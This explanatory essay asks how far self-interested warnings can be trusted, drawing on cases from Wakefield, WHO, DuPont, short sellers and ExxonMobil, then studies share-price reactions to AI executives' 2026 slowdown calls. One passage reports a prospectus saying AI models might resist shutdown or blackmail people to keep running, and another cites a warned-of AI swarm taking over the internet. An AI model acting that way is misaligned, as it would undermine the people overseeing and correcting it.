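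Disclosure also leaves listeners to guess how much to discount a claim. Oostrom cites evidence that doctors discount trials funded by drug companies, but that doesn't show they discount them by the right amount. In the coin experiment, the estimators discounted too little. People can also discount too much, as they did in the experiments where an accusation of conflict of interest damaged a scientific claim as badly as an attack on its evidence.

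### AI researchers and their employers

If AI researchers at different employers gave different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, it would be hard to tell whether money had influenced their answers, because researchers choose their employers partly based on what they already believe. Tappin and colleagues raised this problem.

Researchers' choices about where to work could skew a comparison between company researchers and professors in either direction. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone might refuse to work for a company that builds it, leaving the company with less worried staff. Another person with the same fear might join because the company has the most advanced models to study and a safety team. People who think the technology is overrated are unlikely to apply. If company researchers were more worried than professors, a critic could attribute this to their shares in the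 company, and the researchers could answer that they joined because they were worried, or that they had seen systems the professors hadn't. If they were less worried, the same explanations could apply in reverse.

Following the same researchers over time would be more informative. Each could record her estimate of the danger before she receives a job offer, and again a year after she accepts or declines it. If only those who joined companies changed their estimates, selection would be a much less convincing explanation, though the new employees would also have learned things from inside. Asking both groups to judge the same test results would help separate what they had learned from how they interpreted it.

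Researchers could also borrow the methods that reduced bias elsewhere. A company and its critics could agree on a test in advance and commit to publishing the result. Before seeing the data, each side could write down the strongest reasons its own estimate might be wrong, as the students did with the weaknesses in their cases. Any disagreement that remained would be a better guide to what the two sides had found out about the technology, whoever was paying them.

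## How have self-interested warnings turned out in the past?

Some past disputes are old enough that we can compare what people stood to gain from a warning with whether it was true. The best evidence comes from investors who bet against a company and then publicly accuse it, because researchers have followed up hundreds of their reports. The better-known cases come from medicine and the chemical industry.

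### Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

In February 1998 the British gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in The Lancet about 12 children. According to *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms*, a 2026 review, the paper said that the parents of eight reported autism after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. At a press conference Wakefield made categorical claims that such a small study couldn't support. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, another 2026 review, says UK vaccination rates then fell sharply and measles outbreaks followed.

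Readers of the paper didn't know that Wakefield was working for Richard Barr, a solicitor who hoped to sue the vaccine's manufacturers. The journalist Brian Deer (2006) reported in *MMR doctor given legal aid thousands* that lawyers paid Wakefield more than £400,000, out of £3.4 million in legal aid that went to doctors and scientists supporting the lawsuit. In a later series, *Secrets of the MMR scare*, Deer put the total at £435,643 plus expenses, at £150 an hour, and reported that the arrangement began two years before the paper appeared.

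Deer first exposed the arrangement in The Sunday Times in February 2004, and the news caused a public uproar, according to a summary on his website. That year, 10 of Wakefield's co-authors retracted the claim about autism. The Lancet retracted the whole paper in 2010, and Wakefield lost his right to practise medicine in Britain.

The payments were a good reason to ask how Wakefield had found the 12 children in his study. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, concluded that he had chosen them carefully. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2022 review, he also knew that results from his own laboratory refuted his main theory, that the measles virus caused both bowel disease and autism. If so, his warning was a strategic exaggeration.

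None of this could show whether the vaccine caused autism. Researchers tested that with cohort studies, which follow a large group of children and compare those who had the vaccine with those who didn't. A Danish study published in 2019 covered 657,461 children and found no link, even among children at high risk of autism. That result didn't depend on whether Wakefield had been paid. Other researchers had begun to publish evidence against his claim within a year of his paper, long before they could have known about the money.

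Parents who judged by motives alone had no obvious person to trust. They could distrust Wakefield because of the lawyers, but also the manufacturers, who made money from the vaccine. *Parents' champions vs. vested interests*, a qualitative study of whom parents believed, says the dispute raised questions about perceived conflicts of interest and a lack of trust in people who provide health information.

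### The 2009 swine flu pandemic

In June 2009 Margaret Chan, director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared that a new H1N1 influenza virus had caused a pandemic. The virus spread around the world, but it was milder than many planners had feared, and millions of doses of vaccine went unused.

A year later, Cohen and Carter (2010) reported in the BMJ article *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* that key scientists advising WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from the advice. WHO had never publicly disclosed these ties. An accompanying editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, cited the expert who wrote WHO's guidance on antiviral drugs while Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for consultancy and lectures. Most of the experts had disclosed their ties elsewhere, but WHO would not explain how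 much it had known about those ties or how it had managed them.

The BMJ article suggested that the ties had influenced WHO's recommendation that countries consider buying drugs and vaccines, but it offered no direct evidence, as Medical Xpress (2010) pointed out. Chan replied, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). Even if she was being honest, she could not vouch for the reasoning of the experts who advised her.

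WHO had already commissioned a review by outside experts from 24 countries. In 2011 they reported that WHO had performed well in many ways and had some shortcomings, but they found "no evidence of malfeasance", as quoted in Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*. They also found nothing to support the accusation that WHO had exaggerated the alarm to enrich vaccine companies, according to a news summary by KFF, a health policy organisation.

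Critics could object that WHO had chosen the people who reviewed its conduct. More importantly, a search for deliberate wrongdoing could miss paid advisers who sincerely overrated the drugs. The studies of industry funding give some reason to suspect that this may have happened.

The unused vaccine doesn't settle the dispute either, since governments had to order it before they knew how severe the pandemic would be. A precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary. The critics' case is also stronger against some of WHO's claims than others. Roche's payments were a reason to check whether Tamiflu worked well enough to stockpile, but much less of a reason to doubt that the virus was spreading, which laboratories in many countries could confirm for themselves.

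### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, electronics and foam packaging. CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The following March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

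By then DuPont stood to profit from a ban. It had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. It also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Montreal agreement. In 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers new and possibly more profitable markets when CFCs were becoming less profitable.

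DuPont wasn't certain to profit. The market at stake was worth $2.7 billion a year, but replacements for the main uses were at least five years away and DuPont faced intense competition from abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Still, DuPont was a bootlegger in Yandle's terms, because it had a strong interest in a rule that would force customers to replace an old product with one that few companies could make.

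The warning about ozone was nevertheless correct. In March 1988, the month of DuPont's announcement, an international scientific panel confirmed that the ozone layer had already thinned more than the Montreal negotiators had projected. The ban also did what its supporters hoped, so anyone who had rejected it because DuPont would profit would have been wrong about both the danger and the policy.

But DuPont's support for the ban was weak evidence that CFCs were dangerous. In the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, an environmental lawyer who welcomed the company's announcement called it "a late conversion". DuPont changed its position while both the science and its business prospects were changing, so nobody can tell from the timing which one led to the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves name the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation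 alongside the profit motive. Scientists could measure the ozone, so nobody had to rely on DuPont's word.

DuPont's conduct after 1988 wouldn't have shown whether the company was sincere either. It kept making CFCs in rich and poor countries while it tried to introduce substitutes, according to Smith's (1998) study of its strategy. A critic could have called that hypocrisy, as Newport does when AI companies warn about AI and keep building it, but a defender could have answered that hospitals and food shops still needed refrigerators.

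### Activist short sellers

An activist short seller borrows a company's shares, sells them, and publishes a report accusing the company of fraud or another serious problem. If the price falls, he buys the shares back for less and returns them to the lender. If he sells at $50 and buys back at $35, he makes $15 a share, minus the borrowing fee. Few people profit more directly from alarm, and activist short sellers disclose this financial interest in their reports.

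Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, collected 351 reports by 25 short sellers on companies listed in the United States, published between 1996 and 2018. More than half alleged securities fraud. Brendel and Ryans then checked what happened to the companies:

- 25% lost their stock exchange listing.
- 6% faced an accounting enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets.
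- Other companies bought 18% of them, which Brendel and Ryans treat as neither good nor bad news.
- The remaining 51% had none of these outcomes.

Separately, 15% of the companies restated their accounts.

We can't conclude that a quarter of the reports were right, or that half were wrong, because short sellers choose fragile companies, some of which would have lost their listing without any report. In the month of the report, 3% of the targets lost their listing, compared with 1% to 2% a month for similar companies. A damaging report can also harm an honest company. *Post-apocalyptic*, a study of what happens to the targets, finds that activist short selling raises a company's cost of capital, and argues that the declines it observed are unlikely to be due only to activists picking companies already in decline.

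SEC enforcement is better evidence that a report was accurate, because it mostly concerns conduct from before the report or while the short seller was writing it. The similar companies faced almost no such actions. Brendel and Ryans read every enforcement release that followed a report and found that 64% specifically addressed issues the short seller had raised. That amounts to only about 4% of all the reports, but the SEC weighs the cost of an investigation against the likely penalty before opening one, so it probably leaves many true accusations uninvestigated. The short seller's report may also have prompted some of the SEC's cases, though that would not make the findings less accurate.

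The accused companies have an interest too, and their replies were often uninformative:

| Company's response | Share of reports | Lost listing | SEC enforcement | Restated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied the claims | 28% | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Sued or threatened to sue | 6% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Began an internal investigation | 4% | 50% | 29% | 29% |
| None | 69% | 24% | 7% | 17% |
| All reports | 100% | 25% | 6% | 15% |

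Companies that denied the accusations lost their listings about as often as those that said nothing. Half of those that sued or threatened to sue also lost theirs, though there were only about 20 of them. An internal investigation was a much worse sign. Of the 14 announced, six found wrongdoing and three cleared the company. In the other five, the company never released the results and lost its listing.

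In August 2019 the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud in a report, and its shares fell 11% in a day. The company published a rebuttal and the price recovered. The SEC investigated and found violations related to issues in the report, and in December 2020 General Electric agreed to pay $200 million. Someone who had judged the accusation by the share price a few weeks after the report would have thought Markopolos was wrong.

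Share prices across the whole sample are more consistent with reports that were accurate on average. The targets' shares fell by 4% relative to the market in the three days around a report. *Active Short Selling by Hedge Funds* found a fall of about 7% in a sample of 252 campaigns. Brendel and Ryans found that the targets' shares lost another 30% over the following year, when they should have recovered as investors learned more if the accusations had usually been baseless.

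Another study, in Contemporary Accounting Research, found that close to half the companies targeted by short sellers went bankrupt, lost their listing or had trading in their shares suspended, according to a press report carried by Nordot. The earlier figure of 25% counts only companies that lost their listing, and it covers reports from a different set of short sellers.

Hu and Walther (2020), in *Persistence of Activist Short-Sellers' Performance*, found that short sellers who had picked companies that later lost their listing tended to do it again, but that success at predicting share prices did not persist. What happened to the companies a short seller accused is therefore more useful for judging his warnings than how much money he made.

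### Misleading reports

Critics accuse short sellers of "short and distort", publishing false accusations about a company and buying the shares back before anyone can check. According to Brendel and Ryans, economic theory predicts some of this even from sellers who want to protect their reputation. Honest sellers are sometimes wrong too, so investors can't tell whether a false report was a mistake or a lie. A seller with a good record can therefore lie occasionally and still be believed by some investors the next time.

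Brendel and Ryans cite a 2020 study by the legal scholar Joshua Mitts, which found that anonymous posts attacking companies included distorted claims, apparently meant to profit from a temporary fall in the share price. In Brendel and Ryans's own sample, 56 of the 351 reports were anonymous, but the outcomes that followed them were not noticeably different from those that followed signed reports. Their results may differ from Mitts's because all 25 sellers in their sample published repeatedly, so even those who hid their real names had a reputation to lose. In 2022 DealBook, a New York Times newsletter, reported on a government investigation of short sellers and on proposed rules to restrain them. It also reported on people who argued that abuse was less common than believed. No study cited here measures how many reports are deliberately false.

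Sellers with more at stake have also given more accurate warnings, the opposite of what a motive objection would suggest. A 2024 study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* compared accusations by how heavily investors had shorted the shares beforehand. A year later, the heavily shorted shares had done 25 percentage points worse, after allowing for the accuser's record. The link was stronger when borrowing the shares was expensive and the fees unpredictable, probably because people accept a large and costly risk only when their evidence is good.

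This result depends on what the seller has to do to get paid. A short seller who holds his position for a year profits only if the company turns out to be as bad as he said, but one who buys the shares back the same afternoon profits if other investors believe him for a few hours. Wakefield's hourly fee did not depend on whether the vaccine caused autism. Critics who say that a speaker profits from a warning should therefore also ask whether he would still profit if it turned out to be false.

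### ExxonMobil's private forecasts

ExxonMobil had the opposite incentive, because an oil company gains when people are reassured about climate change. Beginning in 2015, journalists uncovered internal documents in which its scientists had warned managers about global warming since the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how accurate the company's scientists had been.

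Supran and colleagues examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, and found 12 that contained usable temperature forecasts. These included 16 projections dating from 1977 to 2003, some made by the company's scientists and others taken from outside research. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with the warming that later occurred, depending on the method of comparison. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government models from the same era.

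Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% means perfect agreement with the observations and 0% means no better than assuming temperatures would stay the same. The models that ExxonMobil's own scientists built scored 72% to 75%, compared with 69% for the academic and government models. ExxonMobil's scientists estimated that human-caused warming would first become detectable around 2000. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that researchers had detected it.

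Exxon's leaders emphasised doubt in public. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". A graph that Exxon circulated to its managers in 1982 implied a temperature difference of 1.3°C between those two levels.

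Few charges of strategic exaggeration are backed by so much evidence from inside a company, but that evidence doesn't show what Raymond and Tillerson personally thought. They didn't make the forecasts themselves, and could have persuaded themselves that their staff were wrong. The company also didn't keep all of its research secret, since five of the 12 documents were published scientific papers.

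The scientists' accuracy is as important as the executives' denials. A critic who distrusted everything an oil company produced would have rejected forecasts that were as good as anyone's. The company's interest seems to have distorted mainly what executives told the public, rather than its scientists' calculations, so an outsider would have learned far more from the internal briefings than from the press releases.

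Supran and colleagues disclose interests of their own. Two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in them. The group's funders included the Rockefeller Family Fund. A sceptic might also wonder whether journalists had released only the most embarrassing documents. These are reasons to check the study, and that is easy to do because the documents and the temperature records are public.

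### Remembered cases and penalties for error

Nobody can tell from a few famous cases how often self-interested warnings are true, because less dramatic cases seldom get written about. Wakefield became famous because his claim was false, did great harm and involved secret payments. People remember DuPont's change of mind because it helped to produce one of the most successful environmental treaties. They seldom write about a company that exaggerated a hazard and was ignored, or one that correctly reported a minor hazard and gained a few sales. Critics and defenders of self-interested warnings can therefore each make a convincing case by choosing one famous example and leaving out the other.

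The short-seller studies avoid much of this problem because the researchers gathered reports without first checking how they had turned out. But Brendel and Ryans included only sellers who had published more than one report. That excludes sellers who gave up after a badly wrong first report, which may make the group look more reliable than short sellers in general.

Short sellers also face penalties for being wrong that most people who warn about the future do not. If the price rises, they must buy the shares back for more than they sold them for, and there is no upper limit on the loss. One seller in the sample, called The Emperor Has No Clothes, published three reports, and in the roughly three months after each one the target's shares beat the market by an average of 249%. Anyone who had kept betting against those companies would have lost more than twice their stake. If a short seller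 lies, the SEC can bring a fraud charge and the company can sue for defamation, although companies sometimes sue over accurate reports to frighten their critics.

Most fraud accusations also concern past events that left records an auditor can examine. An executive's prediction that AI may cause a catastrophe within twenty years can't be audited this way. He doesn't automatically lose money if he is wrong, and he can sell his shares long before anyone finds out. The short sellers' record is therefore a poor guide to how often a warning like his is right.

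## Do warnings of danger raise share prices?

Critics say AI companies want investors to take danger as a sign of value. If investors do, share prices should rise when executives give warnings, though this is more likely for some warnings than for others. A company that says its model can break into almost any computer is describing a capability that investors may expect customers to pay for, so investors who believe the claim should pay more for the company's shares. An executive who asks the whole industry to slow down is telling investors that new models, and the chips to train them, may sell later than they had hoped. Investors who believe that should pay less for shares in the company's suppliers.

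A request for a slowdown could still benefit the company that makes it, because new rules might hold back competitors or a truce might save it the cost of racing them. A critic who says that warnings raise share prices therefore has to specify which warnings and whose shares before looking at the prices. Otherwise he can find a share that rose after almost any announcement, because some shares rise every day.

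Some warnings combine a claim about AI's capability with a call for a slowdown. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. But he was mainly asking for a slowdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, he proposed that independent monitors check whether companies were developing AI safely, and that democracies set safety standards together and find ways to make Chinese developers comply. Anthropic immediately committed to the monitors. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call, and Amodei said in an interview that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, as reported in CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Stock markets were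 closed for the weekend, so investors first reacted on Monday 14 September.

### How an event study works

Economists measure such reactions with an event study, which compares a share's movement after some news with the movement they would have expected without it. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − beta × market return

Beta is how far a share usually moves when the whole market moves by 1%. Researchers estimate it from the months before the event. They often add a small constant for the share's usual drift, which hardly matters over a single day. They also decide in advance which period to examine. A longer period includes the trades of investors who react slowly, but also more unrelated news.

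Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, closed 3.4% lower that Monday, according to Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 37 points, or 0.48%, to 7,619.98. If Nvidia's beta were 1.5, a figure chosen for illustration, the market's fall would predict a 0.72% drop in Nvidia, and its abnormal return would be −3.4 + 0.72, or about −2.7%.

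The choice of beta makes little difference because the market moved so little. The abnormal return is −2.9% with a beta of 1 and −2.4% with a beta of 2. The choice of index matters about as much. The Nasdaq 100, which has more technology companies, fell 0.8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*. A beta of 1.5 against that index gives an abnormal return of −2.2%.

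Nvidia is also so large that its own fall lowers the index it is compared with. If it makes up 8% of the S&P 500, it caused about 0.27 percentage points of the index's 0.48% fall. The calculation therefore treats part of the reaction to the news as ordinary market movement, and the true abnormal return was slightly worse than −2.7%.

Researchers then ask how unusual such a return is. Suppose Nvidia's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day, which is also an invented figure. A fall of 2.7% or more would then happen on about one trading day in eleven without any special news, so one share's fall on one day is weak evidence. A fall across a whole industry is stronger evidence, because the effects of events at single companies tend to cancel out.

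### The market on 14 September

The Philadelphia chip index fell 5.9%, and Micron, Broadcom and AMD each lost more than 4%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown* describes the fall as the index's worst since July, so a drop this large was unusual but not extraordinary.

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which buy those chips for their data centres, each gained 2% or more. The table uses a beta of 1.5 for every share. That is probably too high for some, but a beta of 1 would change each result by only a quarter of a percentage point.

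| Shares | Change at the close | Abnormal return if beta is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia chip index | −5.9% | −5.2% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.7% |
| SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI | −2% | −1.3% |
| Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | +2% or more each | +2.7% or more each |
| Adobe | +5.3% | +6.0% |
| Intuit | +5.5% | +6.2% |
| Autodesk | +7.8% | +8.5% |

SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo. The table leaves it out because its abnormal return has to be measured against the Japanese market. Amazon was down about 1.6% at 11:26 that morning, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). But prices during the day can be misleading. For example, the Nasdaq composite was down 1.3% at one point and recovered more than half of that by the close.

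Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt chipmakers more than their customers. Cloud companies have to keep building data centres as long as AI is improving quickly. If progress slows, they can stop building and keep selling the capacity they already have, so their cash flow would rise and Nvidia would lose orders. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought Meta and the software companies could use the extra time to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

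Alarm raised some share prices and lowered others, roughly according to who would gain or lose from a slower and more dangerous AI industry. The companies that had profited most directly from the AI boom lost value, while some of the biggest winners were software firms that investors had expected AI to damage. Shares also rose in cybersecurity companies, which sell protection against the kind of attack that Amodei described.

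### What else moved prices that day

Roytburg warned that "everything investors dislike is happening at once". Oil had risen above $108 a barrel that morning because of fighting in the Middle East. The yield on ten-year American government bonds touched 5%, which made shares less attractive by comparison. Traders also saw a roughly 90% chance that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, would raise interest rates that Wednesday.

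An event study removes the effect of such news only if the news moves every share in proportion to its beta. Higher interest rates may hurt companies more when their profits lie far in the future, and chipmakers could be among them. But rates and oil don't explain well why only one of Nvidia and Microsoft fell, since both are large technology companies. This difference is therefore better evidence of a reaction to the slowdown than the fall in chip shares alone.

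The change in share prices can't be attributed to the essay alone. An Anthropic employee had resigned the week before, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Altman had given Fortune an interview that weekend, and on Monday Donald Trump dismissed the warnings on social media. AI shares had also already been under pressure because investors feared that their prices had risen too far. Isolating the essay's effect would require share prices from the minutes after its publication, but it came out on a Saturday, when markets were closed.

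The size of the fall also doesn't show how seriously investors took the call. Suppose a slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30%. If the weekend's news made a slowdown 9 percentage points more likely, the shares should fall by 2.7%. They should fall by the same amount if a slowdown would cut their value by only 10% but had become 27 points more likely. Luria told Roytburg that he doubted a slowdown was happening, since the companies had not announced a halt to training. Giuseppe Sette, co-founder of an investment analytics firm, called any fall in AI shares "simply a buying opportunity".

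### Why suppliers can't stand in for the laboratories

The critics' charge is mainly about Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which was publicly traded in September. Nvidia's share price is a poor substitute for theirs, because Nvidia earns the money that laboratories spend on chips. Its shares would fall in a slowdown whether Anthropic gained or lost. If Anthropic could slow down without losing its lead, it might save money and become more valuable even as its suppliers lost billions. If the slowdown delayed its best products and let competitors catch up, it would lose value too.

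Luria has accused the companies of wanting rules that burden their rivals. He told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation, control its form and so prevent competition. If he is right, the value of the two companies should have risen on 14 September. The fall in chip shares is not evidence for or against his claim.

Shares in companies that invest in the laboratories are only slightly better substitutes. SoftBank may have fallen because Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would probably wait until the next year to sell shares, rather than because investors thought less of OpenAI. The delay postponed a large payment to SoftBank whatever happened to AI development. Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic but have far larger businesses of their own, and that morning Google's parent company Alphabet was up while Amazon was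 down. SpaceX and Alphabet each own a laboratory whose leader had endorsed slower development, and their shares also moved in opposite directions.

Betting markets came closer to measuring the value of Anthropic itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, used them in the autumn to estimate that Anthropic lost about 4% of its value when it reported disappointing revenue growth. If enough people were betting for the prices to be informative, an event study of those markets around 12 September would measure the company's gain or loss better than Nvidia's shares can.

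### Scenarios that frightened investors

In February 2026 share prices fell after pessimistic scenarios about AI had circulated widely. Investors had worried during the year that AI tools would make existing software obsolete, so a story about powerful AI was bad news for anyone who owned shares in a software company. Under the advertising theory, such scenarios should make the industry look good, because they are frightening only if AI is very capable, but many listed companies would lose out if it were.

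A critic could reply that the value those companies lost moved to the laboratories, where nobody could see it because their shares weren't yet trading. That is possible, but the sell-off would then be consistent with the theory without being evidence for it. The order of events also doesn't establish that the scenarios caused the fall. A researcher would first have to show that shares in the companies a scenario described as losers fell further than shares in similar companies it didn't mention.

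In September, nearly the opposite happened. Software shares rose when AI executives asked for a slowdown, as we would expect if investors had seen fast AI progress as a threat to software companies.

### Studies of many events

Averaging over many events reduces the influence of chance. In the working paper *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. They combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one measure of AI use, and estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with it, which they call the company's AI beta.

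They then compared the fifth of companies with the highest AI betas with the fifth with the lowest. In the five days around releases by the leading AI developers, the high-beta group did better by 1.7%. Adjusting for the market and other known patterns, such as differences between large and small companies, reduced the gap to 0.9%. The 1.7% gap was significant at the 1% level, but the adjusted gap was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if releases had no effect, chance could produce a gap at least that large in up to one sample in ten. Releases by other developers had weaker effects.

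The study gives some support to the first half of the advertising theory, that investors reward news of greater capability. It doesn't test the second half, that danger makes the news more persuasive, because Borri and colleagues compared leading developers' releases with other releases and didn't compare releases with and without warnings. Also, most of the companies with high AI betas aren't the ones giving warnings, and the industry with the most positive exposure was retail.

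Two other results suggest that investors respond to more than announcements. When they left out the weeks with major releases, companies with high AI betas still did better by 0.34% a week, down from 0.60% with those weeks included. The gap also remained when they controlled for how often people searched for AI on Google in estimating the betas. But OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use and probably overrepresents developers. The study also covers a short period in which AI was spreading unusually fast.

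Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and found 7,787 that mentioned both AI and risk. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Shen used a computer program to sort them into topics, then matched the topics to seven types of AI risk listed by MIT researchers. Four types appeared in the news clearly enough to study: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

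Economists call a risk "priced" if shares sensitive to it earn different average returns from other shares, usually because investors want to be paid for bearing it. Shen found reliable evidence of this only for misinformation. Shares that tended to rise with misinformation news earned about 0.5% a month more than shares that tended to fall with it, and the result held in all 30 versions of the main test. But most peaks in this news came from AI policy events, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and voluntary safety commitments by technology firms. Shen therefore suggests that investors were reacting to clearer policy rather than to fear of misinformation.

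Shen had no usable measure of AI safety failures, the type of risk closest to Amodei's warning, and so couldn't test it. The study therefore doesn't show that investors ignore the danger of losing control of AI. Evidence that investors demand extra return for a risk also wouldn't show that warnings raise share prices, since a company's shares could jump on the day of a warning even if investors demanded no extra return afterwards.

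Share prices are badly suited to measuring a danger to everyone. Zvi notes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically, so that possibility gives investors no reason to prefer one over the other. An event study can miss such a danger too, because it subtracts the market's movement from each share's. If news made it 2 percentage points more likely that every company would become worthless, every share might fall by about 2%, leaving an abnormal return near zero. Investors may be calm about a share because they think the danger is imaginary, or because selling it wouldn't protect them.

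### Ninety-three pages of risk

In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages were about risks. SpaceX, which had sold shares in June, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus to risks. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to keep running, and that AI might advance faster than the company could evaluate it.

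The warnings in Anthropic's filing are unlikely to be advertising, because companies selling shares have to disclose what could go wrong. Investors who lose money can sue if the prospectus left out an important risk, but hardly ever because it included an unnecessary one. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted a sentence about catastrophe whether executives thought it had a 20% chance or a 0.1% chance, so readers can learn almost nothing from that sentence about what the executives believe.

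The law doesn't fully explain the difference between Anthropic and SpaceX, which also owns an AI laboratory and faces the same rules. Anthropic may have more unusual risks because AI is nearly its whole business, or it may have more cautious lawyers. It may also want to look responsible, since it stresses safety to attract business customers. The founders' letter to investors is better evidence of salesmanship than the risk section, because a company has more freedom over what it says in such a letter. The founders wrote that building AI means harnessing cognition itself, and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good." This is close to what the critics describe, in which a company warns of danger and boasts about its technology's power at the same time.

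Zvi read the prospectus and thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot", which is nearly the opposite of what readers struck by its 93 pages concluded. He says it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated the problem of keeping AI under control as mostly ordinary, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He also says Anthropic made clear it would not slow down on its own, and told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research.

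Both descriptions can be accurate, since a long list can still be bland. The filing presents most of the risks as harm to Anthropic's business, even when the event would be a disaster for everyone. Lawyers have a reason to write this way too, because a prospectus is meant to inform investors about what might happen to their money. The filing's mild tone is therefore almost as poor a guide to what the executives believe as its length.

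Still, Zvi's reading fits poorly with the theory that warnings of existential danger raise share prices. If Anthropic and its banks believed that theory, they had reason to go well beyond the legal minimum when describing the danger in the prospectus. Anthropic talked of a swarm taking over the internet in September and of adverse effects on its business in October, so it seems to expect investors to prefer the October wording. Amodei may have exaggerated in his essay, or Anthropic may have understated the danger in the prospectus. Finding out which would require the company's internal estimates.

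### Anthropic's shares after the flotation

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, investors could put a daily price on a company whose chief executive regularly warned of catastrophe. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers had thought in early October that the company was worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November.

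The price then swung widely:

| Date | Price | |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Offer price |
| 19 November | $97.17 | First close, after opening at $111.50 |
| 25 November | $73.85 | Lowest price during the day |
| 27 November | $91.88 | Close |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Close |
| 3 December | $121.04 | Close |

The rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November is the best evidence so far for the critics. That day Amodei published a second long essay, again calling for the industry to slow down. He announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and safety. The shares rose 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The founders' stake gained roughly $26 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI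 model*, noted that the company faced growing criticism at the time from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies.

An ordinary event study is impossible here because the shares had traded for only six days, too few to estimate a beta or normal daily movement. The market alone is an unlikely explanation, since even with a beta of 2 it would have had to rise by about 8%. But MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) listed other news: a general recovery in AI shares, strong revenue, favourable analyst ratings, and the company's expected entry into widely followed MSCI share indexes. Funds that copy an index have to buy the shares it contains, whatever their managers think of AI. The recovery had also begun before the essay, and by the previous Friday the price was already 24% above its low.

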